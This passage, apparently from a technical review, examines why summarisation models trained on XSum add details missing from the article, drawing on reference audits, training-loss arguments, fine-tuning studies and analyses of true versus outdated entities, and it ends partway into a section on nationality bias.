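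In XSum's training set, one in five names in the reference summaries does not occur in the article, compared with about one in 29 for CNN/Daily Mail. The share of names that do occur is almost the same in XSum's validation set (79.5%) and test set (79.3%). About a third of XSum's references contain at least one name that a program could not find in the article. Nan and colleagues attribute XSum's low share of matching names to the way the dataset was made.

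A third is much less than the annotators' 77%, and the three pairs above help explain the difference. The program accepts a name if any part of it occurs in the article, so "Obama" counts as a match for "Barack Obama". By this rule, "Hasanboy Dusmatov" and "Yuberjen Herney Martinez" are both present in the boxing report, and only "Uzbekistan" is clearly missing. The reference about the jogger has no names, so it cannot fail. The measure also ignores dates, times and numbers, because they can be written in so many ways, so "Ten men" passes. It can also err in the other direction, since a match on whole words would not find "Colombian" in an article that only has "Colombia". When Nan and colleagues checked ten references by hand, though, they found no errors in the recognition or the matching.

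Dates and numbers seem to be missing from the articles even more often than names. According to *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), almost 30% of XSum's summaries contain a date, and roughly 55% contain a date, number or other quantity. Yet fewer than 16% of the test summaries have a quantity that also appears in the article. Some of the other quantities probably appear in the article in a different form, such as "10" for "ten", so this figure understates how many the articles support.

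### Later audits

At least three other groups have had people check XSum references, and each also checked CNN/Daily Mail. Hasan and colleagues hired professional annotators and gave each pair to two of them. They first asked whether the summary conveyed what the article was about, and 8% of the XSum references failed. For the rest, they asked whether the summary had any information that the annotators could not infer from the article without outside knowledge. For *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (2021), Tejaswin, Naik and Liu did the checking themselves, with two of them sorting each pair into one of six classes. Three of the classes were for faulty references: those that were incomplete or irrelevant, those with a name, date or event missing from the article, and those with some other fact missing from it. The third group is the one that corrected references in 2022.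 Its annotators edited a reference only if they had found it inconsistent with the article.

| Audit | XSum references | A reference counted if | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | 500 | all three annotators had marked the same word | 77% | – |
| Hasan and colleagues | about 250 | either of two annotators found additional information | 72% | 25% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 | the researchers agreed on one of the three faulty classes | 55% | 18% |
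| *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* | 500 | annotators had to edit it | about 90% | about 30% |

Rates of unsupported content in XSum range from 55% to 90%, too wide a spread to be due to chance. The rate depends on how strictly people read, but in each of the three audits that covered both datasets, the XSum rate is about three times the CNN/Daily Mail rate.

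The lowest rate comes from researchers who gave each pair a single label. A reader judging a pair as a whole may excuse a first name missing from the article, as the user who posted the boxing report excused several other details. Even so, the two readers initially agreed on the class of only 73% of the XSum pairs and settled the rest by discussion. The highest rate comes from annotators who had to edit each summary until the article fully supported it, so even a small addition called for a change.

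Hasan and colleagues also checked whether references conflicted with their articles, and found no conflicts among the XSum references they checked. This is compatible with the 2020 finding that 7.4% of references had intrinsic errors. If an article never calls Obama president, a reference that says "President Obama" adds information but does not contradict the article.

The comparison with CNN/Daily Mail weakens one argument in the 2020 paper. Maynez and colleagues reasoned that if models hallucinate on XSum, they must also do so on datasets with longer summaries, because longer summaries are harder to write. But CNN/Daily Mail's reference summaries are more than twice as long and much better supported by their articles, and Kryściński and colleagues found inconsistencies in only 30% of the model summaries they read from that dataset. Much of the hallucination on XSum may come from its reference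 summaries, but the 2020 annotation alone could not show whether it did.

It is less clear whether XL-Sum improved on XSum. Hasan's annotators found additional information in 37% of its English summaries, about half the XSum rate, possibly because XL-Sum keeps picture captions in the article text and captions often give full names. But Guo and colleagues scored the references of both datasets with three automatic error detectors and saw no significant improvement. Averaged over many languages, human raters in *mFACE* (2022) judged only 31% of XL-Sum's references to be fully attributable to the article, compared with about two thirds by Hasan's figures for ten languages. The *mFACE* raters judged 44% to 52% of summaries from models trained on XL-Sum to be fully attributable.

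*SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google dataset of about 96,000 summaries with human ratings, also found that many references were not fully supported by their articles. Its raters were full-time employees who had trained on 109 example summaries, and they judged each summary without seeing the reference. Across XSum and three other datasets, in six languages, they rated 54% of the references fully attributable to the source. Google's PaLM, a large language model, reached 69% after fine-tuning on the same datasets and 71% when given only one example. The 71% is partly due to copying, since 14% of those summaries began with the article's opening words. Attribution was also hard to judge. Two raters gave the same answer about the same English summary only 69% of the time.

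Automatic detectors also rank XSum's references low. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), the references averaged 0.62 on DAE, a detector that checks the grammatical links between words against the article. A model's summaries of the same articles averaged 0.69, and human-corrected versions of those summaries averaged 0.90. A second, question-based detector ranked the three in the same order.

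More recently, Gilhuly and Shahzad used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check summaries of 6,370 English articles from XL-Sum. In one test, the model wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. A detail counted as a hallucination if the summary gave a definite answer and the article gave none. In the other test, the model split the summary into separate facts and checked each one against the article. All seven summarisation methods in the study were more consistent with the articles than the references were. One of the seven only copies sentences from the article, so it was almost certain to score well. GPT-3.5-Turbo also wrote some of the summaries it judged, and language models tend to favour their own output. But small models such as BART also scored better than the references. These results are for XL-Sum rather than XSum, and the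 gap would probably have been wider if Gilhuly and Shahzad had not removed every article of under 100 words after their spot check.

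## How training on unsupported targets changes a model

Models trained on XSum write unsupported content about as often as its references contain it. They may have learned to do so from the references, or they may make many mistakes because the task is hard. One reason to think they learned it is that the training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each token of the target.

### Why a guess costs less than an omission

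Take an invented dataset of reports about rugby clubs. Every reference summary names the club's division, and no article does. Among articles that give the model the same clues, 40% of the references say Division One, 35% say Division Two and 25% say Division Three. If the model gives these continuations the probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss at this point in the summary is

$$L=-0.40\ln q_1-0.35\ln q_2-0.25\ln q_3$$

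The remaining probability goes to a summary without a division. This probability does not appear in the formula because every reference includes a division, so assigning it does not benefit the model.

| Model | Division One | Division Two | Division Three | No division | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the references | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 1.08 |
| Treats the divisions as equally likely | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 1.10 |
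| Strongly favours Division One | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1.84 |
| Usually omits the division | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 90% | 3.40 |

The loss is lowest, at 1.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the model's probabilities match the split in the references. A model that assigns a 90% probability to omission and divides the rest equally has a loss of 3.40, of which 2.30 comes from the probability given to omission. False confidence in Division One also raises the loss, but by much less.

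Training therefore gives the model a fair estimate of how uncertain the division is, but its summaries don't show that uncertainty. Summarisation systems usually look for the most probable wording, so this model writes "Division One" every time and is wrong in 60 cases out of 100. If it chose at random according to its probabilities, it would always name one of the three divisions, varying between them, and would be wrong slightly more often, in about 66 cases.

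A few references that omit the division would not change this. If 20% of the references omit it and the rest name divisions in the same proportions as before, the best prediction is 20% for omission and 32% for Division One, so the model still writes "Division One" for every article. If there is only one way to word the omission, the model starts omitting the division when fewer than about 71% of the references name one.

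The argument applies only to details missing from the article. When the article names the division, a model can bring its loss close to zero by reading it there, so the same training also rewards attention to the source. The argument gives reason to expect extrinsic errors of the kinds found in the references, but not confusion between two people who are both in the article. Maynez and colleagues expect extrinsic errors when a model's decoder, the part that writes, gets little information from the article and so works more like a language model continuing a text freely.

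### Errors on XSum and on CNN/Daily Mail

If models learn from their references to add unsupported details, they should add fewer when the references are better supported. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted errors by hand for XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. In 100 summaries by BART trained on XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. For CNN/Daily Mail, they used summaries that Kryściński's group had collected from ten models. Only 14% of these contained an error, and most of the errors were intrinsic. Typically, a model had made a mistake when shortening a sentence or joining two. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

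Goyal and Durrett blame the extrinsic errors on XSum's unsupported references. They attribute many of the intrinsic ones to the references' abstractive style, because a model that learns to combine information from distant parts of an article will sometimes combine it wrongly. XSum's references also differ from CNN/Daily Mail's in that they were removed from the articles themselves. Goyal and Durrett instead describe the CNN/Daily Mail references as more reliable because people wrote them, but journalists wrote the XSum references too.

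Their study compares one pretrained model with a mixture of ten others. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, offer a closer match because one model design is used on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They took 250 articles from each dataset, with summaries by five models for CNN/Daily Mail and four for XSum, and had three people check every sentence. They counted a summary as wrong if a majority found an error in at least one sentence.

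| | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries, all models | 92% | 43% |
| Wrong summaries, pointer-generator | over 96% | 26% |
| Wrong summaries, best model | 83% | 23% |
| Most frequent errors | information from outside the article; wrong names or attributes | wrong names or attributes; unclear or wrong references such as "he" |

The pointer-generator's error rate is almost four times as high on XSum as on CNN/Daily Mail, even though CNN/Daily Mail summaries average three sentences and so have more room for errors. The 43% figure is three times Goyal and Durrett's figure for CNN/Daily Mail, which shows how much such rates depend on the models and the annotators. The gap between the datasets is large in both studies.

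Even in the pointer-generator comparison, the datasets differ in more than how well the articles support the references. The model copied hardly any of its four-word sequences on XSum but most of them on CNN/Daily Mail, and Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that this copying kept its error rate low on CNN/Daily Mail. XSum articles also lack their opening sentences, so a model may misunderstand them however it was trained. Comparing the datasets therefore cannot show how much of the gap in error rates comes from each of unsupported references, abstractive wording and incomplete articles.

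### What changes during fine-tuning

Following a single model through its training avoids some of these problems, because the articles and references stay the same. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS, another pretrained model, and saved copies at ten stages. Each copy summarised the same 800 development articles. The researchers measured how many word sequences the summaries shared with the articles, and used an automatic detector built by Goyal and Durrett to estimate how many summaries contained an error.

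They had expected errors to become rarer as the models learned from the data, but on XSum they became more common. Both models copied heavily at first and then moved towards the wording of the references. BART reached the references' level of abstractiveness after only 10% of its training and PEGASUS after about 30%. From then on the level hardly changed, but the error rate kept rising gradually.

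The researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to individual words in the references to see what the models were learning in the later stages. In one example, an article reports that army experts had dealt with a "suspect package" at an MP's offices. The model learned early to predict "package" with high confidence, and later learned to predict "Party", which the researchers class as unsupported. This is a mild case, since the article mentions an "Alliance MLA", a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Throughout training, the model generally gave unsupported words in the references a lower probability than supported ones.

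We would expect this from the loss argument. Learning to copy names from the article lowers a model's loss on thousands of training pairs at once. When the article lacks a detail, the model can only learn how often each possibility occurs, as with the 40% for Division One, or memorise the answers for particular training articles.

BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7 after the model reached the target abstractiveness. Some of that gain may come from better selection of content, and some from guesses that happened to match the references.

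Errors kept increasing after the amount of copying stopped changing, which is this study's best evidence that abstractiveness is not the whole explanation. On CNN/Daily Mail, by contrast, errors and copying changed together. At 30% of the way through training, BART's copying dropped suddenly and its error rate jumped. The main weakness is that a detector rather than a person judged the summaries, so a fault in the detector could distort the trend.

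Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FactPEGASUS*, found the same rise in a smaller version of BART. During fine-tuning on XSum, the share of summaries with an error increased by 8 percentage points, again according to Goyal and Durrett's detector. A second detector also showed a decline in factuality, but neither experiment included human judgements at each stage of training.

### Other causes of the errors

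Imitating the references cannot explain all of the models' errors. In the 2020 annotation, intrinsic errors were more than twice as common in the models' summaries as in the references. The difference was statistically significant for all four models, and Maynez and colleagues attribute it to weak understanding of the article as a whole. Copying words from the article does not solve the problem. The pointer-generator, which could do this, had the fewest summaries with extrinsic errors but the most with intrinsic ones, because it could copy words without capturing how they were related.

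However, the two types of error do not correspond exactly to different causes. Suppose a model has learned that BBC openings usually give a politician's office, and the article mentions "mayor" somewhere. If the model writes "former mayor", annotators count an intrinsic error, although the habit of giving an office may come from the references. The excess of intrinsic errors is still good evidence that models misread articles, but it does not measure how often they do.

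Pretraining also affects how much unsupported content a model produces, even when the references stay the same. In the 2020 annotation, the pretrained Transformer, BERTS2S, had a rate of unsupported content about six percentage points lower than the Transformer without pretraining. Maynez and colleagues think that pretraining made the model more confident about predicting words from the article. But the two models did not differ significantly in extrinsic or intrinsic errors when each type was tested separately. The improvement is also small compared with the amount of unsupported content that remains. Pagnoni and colleagues found that pretrained models had about half the error rate of an older system on CNN/Daily Mail, while on XSum BERTS2S improved on the models without pretraining by only about ten percentage points. Pretraining seems to help less when the references contain information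 that is not in the article.

Abstractive wording could also explain a model's factual errors, and it is the hardest alternative to separate from the effect of unsupported references. A copied sentence is almost always faithful, but rewording it can change the meaning. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a way to check summaries using questions and answers, reports more factual errors in more abstractive sentences.

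Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Faithful or Extractive?* by dividing training sets into quarters according to coverage, the share of a reference's words that occur in the source. They fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter and asked people to judge summaries of 200 articles. They used Gigaword's headlines and WikiHow, where a model condenses a paragraph of instructions, and left out XSum because so many of its references are unsupported.

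| References used for training | Gigaword: coverage of output | Gigaword: faithful | WikiHow: coverage of output | WikiHow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50% | 72% | 81% | 68% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Most extractive quarter | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% |

Errors therefore increase with abstractiveness even on datasets with far fewer unsupported references than XSum. A model can become more faithful just by copying more, which matters when evaluating any method meant to reduce hallucination. But the experiment may not isolate the effect of wording, because references that share few words with the source have more room for added facts, so the most abstractive quarter may also be the worst supported. Coverage also does not reliably predict the size of the effect. On WikiHow, faithfulness rose 23 points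 with a 9-point rise in coverage, whereas on Gigaword it rose only 17 points with a 37-point rise.

Abstractive summaries can also be faithful. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the most abstractive faithful summary from the four Gigaword models, 98% of their selections were faithful, with a coverage of 64%. An ordinary BART trained on all the data reached 83% with a coverage of 76%. The models could often produce a summary that was both reworded and correct, but identifying it required human judgement.

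Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the wording without changing the training. As a trained BART model wrote, they multiplied the probability of a summary by

$$\lambda_h(f)=2^{-f^2/h^2}$$

for every copied fragment of f words. With h set to 2, a copied pair of words halves the probability and a copied run of four words divides it by 16, so the model looks for other wording. The researchers collected human judgements of 10,200 summaries made with different settings.

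Without a penalty for copying, people judged 91% of the sampled sentences from the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail faithful. With the strongest penalty, the model's score on the researchers' abstractiveness scale rose from 18% to 71%, and the share of faithful sentences fell to 77%. Forced rewording thus caused errors even though the model's reference summaries were fairly well supported. The training data also mattered, since at an abstractiveness of 50% the trend lines give 84% faithful sentences for CNN/Daily Mail and 69% for Multi-News, whose summaries each cover several articles. Dreyer and colleagues also found that models trained on CNN/Daily Mail and on XSum differed in faithfulness at similar levels of abstractiveness, so XSum's wording alone does not explain its error rate. XSum's incomplete articles remain a possible cause, because each model summarised articles from its own dataset.

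A more direct test keeps the XSum articles and changes the references. Wan and Bansal fine-tuned their own version of PEGASUS on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 XSum pairs. Its summaries began to become less faithful with only ten pairs. The same happened to a model they pretrained to prefer faithful sentences. They then used a program to remove or replace unsupported names in the references, and added a training objective that teaches the model to tell a correct summary from a corrupted one. With these changes, the share of summaries with an error fell as the number of pairs grew.

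Ten pairs are hardly enough to teach a model which facts to add, even if it trains on them many times, but they may be enough to teach it that a summary can go beyond the article, or simply that it should copy less. The reversal suggests that the references are the cause. However, the researchers changed the training objective at the same time, and removing unsupported names from a reference also brings it closer to the article's wording.

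### Facts that are new to a large language model

Developers train large language models in a similar way when they fine-tune them on example answers. If an answer contains a fact that the question doesn't give and the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model can lower its loss only by guessing or memorising. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using short factual questions with no accompanying text.

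To find out which questions the model could already answer, the researchers collected 170 answers to each one under varied prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if none was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had fitted all the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped.

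The relationship was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here N is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. For a training set that is half unknown, the formula gives a drop in accuracy of about 4.2 percentage points from fitting the unknown half. The measured drop from the best stopping point to the end of training was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Training on unknown facts about where places are even made the model worse at answering questions about who founded things.

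The late learning and the growing error rate resemble the results for BART on XSum. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support. However, they tested only one model, and they measured whether it still answered questions correctly from memory, whereas a summariser has an article to read.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a case closer to the rugby example. They reasoned that a model lowers its loss on training questions it cannot answer by learning one "blind guess" for all of them, which matches the spread of their target answers. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, this was true only of the familiar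 questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, both models favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

Kang and colleagues also changed the unfamiliar targets to "I don't know" in a set of trivia questions. The model then gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model's use of that answer no longer depended on familiarity. So the content of the targets that a model cannot infer determines its output when it lacks the information. They got a similar result with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers. A correct choice scored 2 and a wrong one −3, so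 a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when declining to answer also scored −3, and to decline when declining scored 0. Likelihood training on the rugby references resembles the scheme that penalized declining, since it penalizes omission most.

Later work suggests that something other than learned guessing caused the loss of accuracy in Gekhman's experiment. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues had found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the original effect in newer models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but stayed stable when the training set contained only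 known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from being trained to answer without knowledge, both sets should have caused it. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes never lowered it by more than 4, however many there were. Mixtures fell in between. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly overwrite or disturb stored facts about similar things.

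This limits the parallel with XSum. Forgetting which country Milan is in reflects damage to a model's stored knowledge, whereas a model that adds a division to a rugby report may be doing what it learned from its targets. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Their measure would miss a new habit of guessing at the other questions, so their result does not contradict Kang's.

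A more recent experiment uses long answers, which can mix known and unknown claims as an XSum reference mixes supported and unsupported ones. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the responses in an instruction dataset into separate claims and questioned a small Qwen model about each. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge were unknown to the model. They then made three versions of the dataset with the same prompts, in which all, half or none of these claims were known, trained a model on each version, and had the models write biographies of 500 people.

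| Known claims in training answers | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known claims alone made the model more accurate, but partly because it wrote less. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet only the model trained on known claims alone refused often. As in Kang's trivia experiment, it may have learned when to refuse because its other targets stayed within its knowledge. Training on half unknown claims did as much damage as training on only unknown claims, both on these biographies and on a broader test. However, the training answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last.

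The unsupported targets in all these experiments contain facts the model doesn't know. An XSum summary is unsupported when it contains details missing from the article, so the closest equivalent is a language model that answers from documents it has been given. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of such a system, in which Thulke and colleagues removed training examples whose answers were unfaithful to the retrieved documents. The model's answers then became more faithful.

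## Whether the invented details are true, and where models get them

A detail that a summariser adds without support from the article may still be true, though whether that makes it acceptable depends on the summary's purpose. In the 2020 annotation, few of the summaries with unsupported content were entirely true. When researchers later checked the added names individually, about half were correct.

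### Should a summary add true details?

Maynez and colleagues accept added details if they are true and improve the summary. For example, a sports report is more engaging if the writer understands the game.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an XSum article about asylum seekers in the EU that mentions only a "Mr Juncker". BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are both correct, and readers who see only the summary need them to understand the news.

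Some added details can be traced to sources outside the article. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) discuss a report of a fire at a firm called Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference summary mentions a "plastics factory in Cambridgeshire", though neither detail is in the article. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists Plasgran's industry as plastic recycling and Wimblington's county as Cambridgeshire. Dong and colleagues report that 59.9% of the places named in XSum's references do not appear in the article, and that 31.6% of those are one link away in Wikidata from something the article mentions.

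Most of the missing places still have no source. An article's names also lead to an average of 790 Wikidata facts about places, so a model has to work out which one belongs in the summary. Dong and colleagues tried this with a second model that could look up facts and replace names in a finished summary. Among names absent from the article, the second model raised the share of places that matched the reference summary from 69% to 73%, but it lowered the share for people from 80% to 76% and for organisations from 67% to 50%.

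Other researchers require the article to support every statement. *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic checks of factual consistency on 11 datasets, disregards whether an unsupported statement is true. It argues that judgments of truth depend on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, and that whether a given text supports a statement is a better-defined question.

The strict rule also has a practical argument in its favor. Another of BART's summaries reports the first anniversary of a siege at "the Waverley cafe" in Sydney. The siege took place at the Lindt cafe, and neither name appears in the article. "Waverley" reads as naturally as "Jean-Claude", and a reader with only the article and the summary cannot tell which addition is right and may assume that both came from the BBC. An annotator can look up each name, but a reader who had to do so would save little time by reading a summary.

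Both sides object to "Waverley" but disagree about "Jean-Claude". The case for allowing "Jean-Claude" is stronger if most added details are true or if a system can identify the true ones.

### Half of BART's added names were true

Cao and colleagues used BART, trained on XSum, to summarise 800 random articles from the test set. A program found 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in the summaries. Two of the researchers and three graduate students then labelled them by hand. They first checked whether the article supported each property of the entity. In the Juncker example, the article supports the surname but not the first name or the title. They looked up unsupported details in sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search, and if they found no evidence either way, they labelled the entity non-factual.

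| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

The paper concludes that more than half of the hallucinated entities are factual. This is correct for extrinsic additions, where 441 of 862 (51%) were true, but the share falls to 48% when intrinsic errors are included. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 800 entities.

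The share also depends on what counts as an inference. One article reports that the actress Keira Knightley married in "Mazan, Provence", and BART's summary put the wedding in France. The annotators labelled "France" unsupported but true, although anyone who knows where Provence is can infer it. Under the standard that lets readers infer Portugal from Lisbon, "France" would count as supported, and a smaller share of the remaining additions would be true.

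### Why the 2020 figure was much lower

In 2020, annotators confirmed as true only 11% of the BERTS2S summaries that had unsupported content. They judged each summary as a whole, so one wrong detail was enough to fail a summary with several right ones.

The entity counts give a rough idea of how much this matters. If BART's true and false additions were scattered at random over the 800 summaries, about 38% of the summaries with an addition would have no false one. Counting whole summaries would therefore lower the 51% to 38%, still far above 11%.

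Several other differences probably account for the rest:

- Maynez's annotators marked any unsupported words, including descriptions and events. Cao's looked only at entities, which are easier to look up.
- The 2020 figure includes summaries that misrepresented the article. The 51% leaves intrinsic errors out.
- BART is a stronger model than BERTS2S. Within the 2020 study, BERTS2S, the only pretrained model, already had the highest share confirmed as true.
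- In 2020, all three annotators had to judge a summary true, whereas Cao and colleagues appear to have used a single label for most entities. This probably mattered least, because the 2020 annotators rarely disagreed about truth.

The higher figure is not very reassuring. About half of the added names were right, but the 800 summaries still contained 421 names that were false or unconfirmed, roughly one for every two summaries.

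### Telling true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues noticed that BART had often given its unsupported names a low probability, and they tried to use this to detect the false ones. They hid one entity in a finished summary and measured how well two models could restore it. The first was the original pretrained BART, which saw only the rest of the summary. The second was a BART that they had trained to restore names hidden in XSum's references, and it also saw the article. For an entity e with the tokens e₁ to eₙ, the rest of the summary c and the source article S, the two probabilities are

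$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(e_t\mid e_{<t},c)\qquad p_{\text{post}}(e)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_{\text{XSum}}(e_t\mid e_{<t},c,S)$$

They expected the article to have little effect on the probability of a false name. For example, an article about a siege in Sydney that gives no location does little to make "Waverley" more likely than other cafes. But the article often contains clues to a true addition, such as a surname and a mention of the European Parliament in the case of Juncker.

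In the first version of the paper (2021), the average probability given the article was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. We would expect the gap between true and false additions from the training-loss argument, because a model spreads its probability over several answers when the article does not single one out.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the two probabilities and on whether the entity appears in the article. It labels a new entity based on the 30 most similar ones in the annotated data. In the test, it correctly classified entities as true or false in 91.0% of cases, compared with 85.8% for the best of five other methods. Both results are less impressive given that calling every entity true would be right about 85% of the time, because the article supports most of them.

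The classifier relies mostly on the probability computed with the article. Removing it lowered the F1 score from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the probability computed without the article lowered it only to 80.1. In a harder test, the classifier had to separate supported entities, true additions and false additions. Only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correct, and it identified just 56% of the false additions. A system that kept the additions this classifier approved would still include many wrong names.

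A more basic limit is that the second model learned from XSum's references. A high probability therefore means that a BBC journalist would probably have written the name in an article of that period, not that the name is factually correct.

### How much comes from XSum itself

BART could have learned the true additions from its pretraining text or from XSum's training set. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained another name-restoring model from the same pretrained BART, this time on CNN/Daily Mail. The two models gave similar probabilities to entities supported by the article. But the XSum model gave many of the true additions a high probability, while the CNN/Daily Mail model gave them a very low one. Both models had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the later training.

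The researchers also searched each training set for the ten articles most similar to the one being summarised and counted how often the added name appeared in them. They compared two groups of true additions.

| True additions | Mentions in similar XSum articles | Mentions in similar CNN/Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| Much more probable under the XSum model (about 150 times or more) | 2.19 | 0.77 |
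| No more probable under the XSum model | 2.85 | 2.46 |

The names that only the XSum model predicted were much easier to find in XSum. XSum's random split between training and test articles makes such matches more likely.

This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody removed the related articles and retrained the model. The CNN/Daily Mail model may also have learned some of the names, but been trained by its better-supported reference summaries not to predict names missing from the article.

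*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) supports the idea that models learn some of their wording from XSum itself. The paper compares a summariser's predictions with those of two models that cannot see the article, one fine-tuned for summarisation and one only pretrained. This comparison identifies word pairs that the summariser learned to produce during fine-tuning. The pairs identified on XSum were far more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/Daily Mail's.

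### When the facts have changed

XSum's articles end in 2017, so details learned from them should become outdated when offices change hands. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) with a benchmark, TempoSum. They used Wikidata to find political offices and politicians whose entries had changed after 2019, then collected 2,260 BBC articles and 3,250 CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned both the person and the office.

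The researchers tested PEGASUS and a Transformer that had not been pretrained. The versions trained on XSum summarised BBC articles, and those trained on CNN/Daily Mail summarised CNN articles. The researchers drew 150 articles at random from each source, and two of the researchers judged each summary. They called an unsupported detail outdated if it had been true before the article appeared, and unverifiable if they found no evidence for it at any date. They also counted ungrammatical sentences as unverifiable.

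A 2020 BBC article about the prime minister's announcement of a lockdown names Boris Johnson, but PEGASUS wrote that "Prime Minister David Cameron has defended the government's response to the outbreak". Cameron was prime minister for most of the years that XSum covers, and Cheang and colleagues think the model had memorised the link between his name and the office.

| Articles from 2020–2022 | Model | Summaries with outdated details | Summaries with unverifiable details |
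|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | PEGASUS | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| BBC | Transformer, no pretraining | 33.3% | 67.6% |
| CNN | PEGASUS | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| CNN | Transformer, no pretraining | 4.7% | 26.8% |

In all, 61% of PEGASUS's summaries of the later BBC articles had unsupported content, compared with 10% of its summaries of CNN articles. Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to XSum's references, which teach a model to rely less on the article. The model trained on CNN/Daily Mail probably also copied more, as in other comparisons of the two datasets. Outdated details would be less common in summaries of ordinary news, because the researchers chose articles involving an office whose holder had changed.

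They also conclude that pretraining encourages outdated details, since PEGASUS had more of them than the plain Transformer on BBC articles. The evidence is thin. The BBC percentages correspond to fractions of 108 summaries, apparently those both judges agreed on, so the models differ by only seven summaries. On CNN articles, the Transformer had one more than PEGASUS.

The Transformer had no pretraining, so XSum was its only source of facts about politicians, yet a third of its summaries contained outdated details. This is more direct evidence than Cao's that models pick up such facts from XSum's training set.

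Cheang and colleagues also tested CLIFF, which trains a model to tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. With CLIFF, PEGASUS correctly named Johnson, and the share of summaries with outdated details fell from 40% to 25% on the later BBC articles. On later CNN articles, however, CLIFF increased unsupported content from 10% to 18%.

Stored knowledge that conflicts with the article is a wider problem for fine-tuned summarisers. Song, Park and colleagues (2024) write in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models* that inconsistent summaries are particularly likely when the two conflict.

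### Guessing a nationality from a name

Some associations come from pretraining instead. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a summariser would assign people a nationality because of their names, even when the text gave a different one. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality, and replaced only the name with that of someone from another country.

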